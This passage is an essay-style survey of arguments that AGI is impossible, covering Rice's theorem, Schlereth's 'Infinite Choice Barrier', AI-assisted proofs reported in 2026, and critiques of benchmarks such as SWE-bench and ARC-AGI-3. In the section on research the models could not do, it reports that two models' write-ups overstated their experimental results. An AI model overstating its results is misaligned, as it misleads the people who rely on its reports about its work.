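
Fox also disputes whether Rice's theorem applies to intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues used it in 2021 to argue that no general test can determine whether a machine is intelligent, or whether it will harm people. Fox replies that the theorem covers only what a program computes, not how it computes it. Two programs can give identical answers while one takes a second and the other a billion years. If intelligence requires reasonable speed, as Fox conjectures, Rice's theorem does not cover it, and it remains open whether a general test for intelligence exists.

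This escape from the theorem may be narrow. Suppose that an intelligent program must answer questions of every length well and within some time limit. For any program P, we can write a program R that responds to a question of length n by first running P for n steps. If P has stopped by then, R loops forever. Otherwise, R gives an intelligent answer. As long as the time limit leaves room for the extra steps, R is intelligent if and only if P never stops, so a perfect test for intelligence would again solve the halting problem. A test that sets a finite list of questions, with a deadline for each, avoids this problem because an examiner can run the program and mark its answers.

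*The Relativity of AGI* also uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no computable procedure can correctly certify, for every possible agent, whether that agent is an AGI relative to a given set of tasks and budget of resources. The theorem assumes that at least one agent is an AGI and at least one is not, so it cannot show that AGI is impossible. If no agent were an AGI, that assumption would be false, and a procedure that always answered "no" would be correct.

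The proof also has a weakness that Fox's distinction helps explain. Rice's theorem is about all programs, whereas *The Relativity of AGI* considers only agents that stay within fixed limits on time, memory and other resources. An examiner could test such an agent on every task in a finite set.

*The Relativity of AGI* also shows, without relying on Rice's theorem, that no examination can be reliable in every case if the examiner sees only a sample of tasks and knows nothing about how often each kind comes up. For example, if an agent fails at one task in a thousand, 100 random tests will miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time. An agent can also stop qualifying as an AGI after a small change in circumstances. Suppose that an AGI must succeed at 95 per cent of its tasks. An agent that succeeds at all its current tasks would no longer qualify if a task it always fails came to make up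 6 per cent of the total. Human experts have the same problem when their work changes.

*The Relativity of AGI* concludes that recursive self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on a machine's ability to certify its own generality. But a machine could rely on tests instead, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. The paper itself says that its framework does not argue against progress in AI.

Max Schlereth does draw the stronger conclusion. In 2025, he published what he called a proof that AGI is impossible, based on an "Infinite Choice Barrier". It concerns any program that always gives an answer, and an infinite collection of problems, each with a best answer. Schlereth claims that for any margin of error, however large or small, the program will miss the best answer to some problem by at least that much. The reasoning is roughly this:

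1. Being close to the best answer on every problem is a property of what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it.
2. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide which programs have this property.
3. So no program has it.

The last step does not follow. If the problems were sums, the same reasoning would show that no program can add. The first step also assumes that some programs have the property, which contradicts the conclusion.

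Schlereth could repair the argument by choosing problems whose best answers no program can compute, such as halting questions. The argument would then rest on Turing's 1936 theorem, which implies that every program gets some of these questions wrong. But people get some of them wrong too, so the theorem does not rule out AGI, which Schlereth defines as a system that performs all cognitive tasks at or above the human level. He suggests that people sometimes decide what machines cannot compute, but he allows that they "may still be wrong", and a machine can also guess and be wrong.

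He also argues from statistics that learning must fail in some areas of life, such as business, because rare events there can be so extreme that the average outcome is infinite. But an infinite average does not make everything about a process unlearnable. Suppose the chance of an outcome larger than x is 1/x, for every x above 1. The average outcome is infinite, yet half of all outcomes are below 2, and anyone can learn this by recording a few thousand of them.

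Schlereth also argues that a program has a finite set of symbols and so cannot invent a concept outside that set. In his example, an AI that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at the idea that time is relative. He confuses the symbols with what people can express by combining them. Einstein introduced relative time in 1905 in ordinary German and standard mathematical notation, and a computer can store the whole paper as a string of zeros and ones.

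## Whether the achievements of AI systems can refute an impossibility argument

If someone argues that no machine can do X, and a machine then does X, the argument has failed. If its logic is valid, at least one of its premises is false, even if nobody can yet say which. But the achievement has to be a case of X as the argument defines it. A machine's ability to beat everyone at chess, for example, has no bearing on the claim that no machine can enjoy the game.

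An AI system's failures prove much less than its successes, because a later system may succeed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude could not resolve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but had found a smaller result while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", but a proof appeared three months later.

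### The theorems of autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected frequency. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million cannot exceed about 550, and as one counts higher, this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number reached.

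On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is correct, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that forecasters had still been expecting a proof in 2035 one week earlier.

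OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company's model attempted about 4,000 major open problems and made progress on 372. It completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Results took an average of about three hours of computing each.

OpenAI's models also found the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen lowered the best known exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI released a method with exponent 9/4 on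 2 October, and a proof that no method can do better on 24 November. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 means a billion multiplications instead of the schoolbook method's trillion.

The November paper is itself a proof of impossibility, and a good one, because it defines exactly which arithmetic operations a method may use.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. AI is also not just good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, these made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

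### Research that the models could not do

The mathematician Yates thinks AI has overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours" (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). AI has done less well in other kinds of research.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

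Epoch AI then tested six models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

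These findings are good evidence that the models are not yet AGI, in the sense of matching people across the whole range of cognitive work. But they do little to show that no machine ever will be, for the same reason that Claude's failure in August was poor evidence about the Riemann hypothesis.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, gives two reasons to expect that a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis would fall short at office research. One is that a gifted mathematician, Alpöge, guided Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) gives Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows what a person and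 a machine can do together. But this objection hardly applies to the October results, most of which, Torres notes, came from a single prompt.

Marcus's other, stronger reason is that Lean can check mathematical proofs automatically, and few other fields have anything like it. Yudkowsky draws a more alarming conclusion from the same fact, that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI. The models did badly in Epoch AI's first experiment, which is a fair test of this idea because anyone can measure how much a training method helps. However, each attempt at a training method takes computing time and money, and learning from a few expensive experiments may be much harder than learning from millions of cheap checks. More recent models may also do better.

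### Mathematical insight

The achievements of AI systems do not affect the formal version of the Gödelian argument, since a new theorem proved in Lean is just one more theorem of a formal system. Lucas's 1961 argument would be just as strong if a machine settled every open problem in the journals.

The informal claim behind the argument is more exposed. Penrose holds that mathematicians see truths by a kind of understanding that no computer has. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to one of his P-sentences, which say that a particular computation never halts. In 2002, the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is true if and only if every whole number n satisfies

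σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln Hₙ

Here σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. For n = 6, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 and the right side is about 12.83. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a program that tests every n in turn, and stops if the inequality ever fails, will run forever. Mathematicians tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years before one of them, working with a computer, succeeded.

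This would be very surprising if computers had no capacity for finding mathematical reasons, and so would the October results, to which people contributed much less. The machines now have a good deal of understanding, if "understanding" means the ability to find out why difficult statements are true. If it means a conscious experience, they may have found the proofs without it, and no theorem will settle whether they did.

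Some philosophers and mathematicians have responded by setting a higher standard for proofs. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people must be able to understand a proof, share it and gain insight from it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) hold that a theorem becomes accepted only once people have read, criticized and absorbed its proof. They call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" because it uses up the limited attention of the people needed for that work.

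This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from proofs, and 17 million lines of code do not provide it. But using it to defend the view that machines cannot do mathematics changes the question from whether a machine can find out that a hard theorem is true to whether it can explain the theorem to us.

AI systems have had some success even on the new question. The computer scientist Rafael Pass found his own constructive proof of OpenAI's 9/4 method. By the end of October, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had also explained the method to other specialists. The mathematician Roman Sauer, who recognized the central trick in two of the October solutions as one of his own, calls those solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

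### Whether a model can surpass the people it learned from

Sauer's experience bears on another popular argument, which has no single author. It runs as follows:

1. Developers train a language model to predict text that people have written.
2. A perfect predictor would write exactly as people do.
3. So better training brings a model closer to the human level but can never take it higher.

Predicting a text is often harder than writing it, contrary to what the argument assumes. The author of a web page containing the line "10,403 = 101 × 103" could have started with 101 and 103 and multiplied them. A model given only "10,403 =" has to find the factors, which for large numbers is far harder than multiplying. Yudkowsky made the same point about language models in 2023. A model that predicted all human writing perfectly would need abilities that no writer has.

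A model can also do better than each of its sources by combining them. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. This advantage disappears if they all make the same mistakes. Developers also train models against external tests, as they did with chess and Go, so the models do not learn by imitation alone.

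Matrix multiplication is an especially clear counterexample to the claim that a model can only repeat its sources. The literature contained no proof that the exponent was 9/4, and many of the experts who wrote that literature expected it to be 2, so a model that could only repeat its sources would have answered 2.

The weaker claim that models recombine human ideas and do not produce new ones has not been refuted, and there is some evidence for it. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's observation that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Marcus had not heard of any new technique in it. Epoch AI's models also relied on existing ideas.

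But being restricted to recombining known techniques does not limit a system much. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four techniques from 1,000, and no mathematician can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Sauer himself repeats the old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If people do mathematics by recombination, then recombination is hardly a reason why machines cannot exceed them.

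### Landgrebe and Smith on benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith dispute a different kind of evidence, language models' rising scores on standard benchmarks. Their paper, dated three days after OpenAI's October release, does not deal with open problems.

Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems with automatic tests that check whether a model's repair works. The best systems scored about 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 82 of them. They also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, probably because these public solutions had been in the training data, a problem known as contamination. On SWE-bench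 Pro, which uses code that is not public, leading models scored only about 23 per cent at its release. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the problems in SWE-bench Pro are also longer and harder.

Contamination makes scores on SWE-bench Verified too high, while faulty tests that reject correct repairs make them too low. The discussion of these defects omits their opposite effects. The figure of 59.4 per cent concerns faulty tests, and OpenAI's staff looked only at problems the model had failed. It is therefore a good reason to distrust the benchmark, but not to think that the models are worse than their scores.

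Landgrebe and Smith also criticize Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. This can inflate a score even if every version is equally good. If the scores of 20 such versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 19 points too high on average.

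They see all these problems as cases of Goodhart's law. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Epoch AI's results support this view. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks but were 17 points apart on Epoch's actual work.

Open problems avoid most of these defects. A model cannot memorize a proof that nobody has written, and Lean does not give higher marks to long or confident answers, as models that grade other models sometimes do. Selective reporting is also less of a worry when we know that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372. Goodhart's law still applies in one respect, because even valid proofs may be a worse guide to general ability in a machine than in a human. A person who proved a famous conjecture would almost certainly be good at many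 other things, but a machine might not be, especially if its developers concentrated on mathematics because proofs are easy to check.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the benchmark audits weaken the evidence that AI systems have general intelligence, but are not evidence that a machine with general intelligence is impossible. Their thesis covers every possible machine, whereas the failures of benchmarks are "contingent and particular". They are right, and a future model's failure on a test would not be evidence of impossibility either.

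### Inputs that no training data contained

Their one prediction is that machines would fail constantly renewed tests that developers could not train for, because machines cannot "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or part of a word.) As evidence that this is already happening, they cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles became complex enough.

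Taken literally, the prediction is false. A 30-word question is very probably a sequence of words that nobody has written before, and language models routinely answer such questions. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean new kinds of situation, not just new sequences of words.

ARC-AGI-3 matches the test they describe fairly closely. It consists of small interactive games that come without instructions and require no language or specialist knowledge. A player has to explore each game, work out its goal and plan how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the plan to build hundreds of "never-before-seen" environments for it and to compare how efficiently people and machines learn them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the environments, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

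In March, this looked like a striking confirmation of the prediction, but by November it no longer did. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on that setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that each game has fixed rules, so it is what they call a logic system and not a complex one. They could add that developers had eight months to prepare for this style of test, even if the particular games were new to the models, and that a 30-point gap between two setups suggests that part of the score depends on how developers present the task. These are fair points, so ARC-AGI-3 does not refute the claim about complex, non-ergodic environments. It does count against the simpler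 claim that models cannot handle anything unlike their training data.

A more awkward problem is that the prediction is about tests that resist optimization, yet in the same discussion Landgrebe and Smith are confident that nobody can design an evaluation that detects reliability in a changing world without becoming a target for optimization. If such tests cannot exist, nobody can check the prediction, and whenever a machine does well, they can reply that its developers must have optimized for the test. They would do better to drop the claim that such tests are impossible and describe a test whose result they would accept.

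### Arguments that are compatible with any performance

Some of the impossibility arguments could not be refuted by anything a machine did. The Gödelian argument is one. The strict versions of Bringsjord's and Wiedermann's arguments are others, because a Turing machine could have produced anything that a machine produces in a finite time. A machine might cure every disease and design its own successors without exceeding what a Turing machine can compute.

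An impossibility theorem is not flawed just because no achievement could refute it. No drawing could refute the proof that ruler and compass cannot trisect an angle of 60°, and if someone produced an apparent trisection, we would look for the mistake in the drawing. But if an argument is compatible with anything a machine might do, we cannot use it to predict what machines will do, so it should not reassure anyone who wonders about that.

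The Ingenia Theorem is in a similar position, because it counts only resemblance to people as success. AI may even strengthen the argument, because the theorem depends on an unproven assumption that implies P ≠ NP. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that specialists have regarded as a warm-up for it since the 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). These proofs do not establish P ≠ NP. If an AI system proved that too, it would make the theorem's assumption more credible by doing something no human mathematician had managed.

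Other arguments make predictions that could turn out to be false. The argument about human data implied that models would not go beyond what people knew, but models have done so. Researchers can also check Thorstad's expectation that improvements will get harder to find. Landgrebe and Smith's thesis would be much harder to defend if a machine ran a business or a household for several years as well as a competent person does, despite changes nobody had foreseen. Nobody has shown this yet, and Epoch AI's findings suggest that current models would struggle.

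An argument can also become untestable if its supporters keep revising it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) calls this a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics respond to each achievement by denying that they ever doubted it, then name another that would really impress them. Sometimes a revision is justified. Many people once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, and when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the sensible conclusion was that they had been wrong about chess. But someone who replaces a test should say what was wrong with the old one and name the new one before a machine passes it. According to Yudkowsky, the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. That makes it harder to dismiss as something that merely turned out to be easy for computers.

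Believers in a singularity can avoid refutation just as easily. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes about the future of AI depend less on technical facts than on assumptions about history, including how long a prediction has to come true. No delay can refute the claim that AGI will arrive eventually. In 1983 Vinge said he was more certain that the singularity would come than of how it would come. The historian Henry Adams, by contrast, set a deadline. In 1909 he extrapolated from the growth of coal production to the growth of thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.
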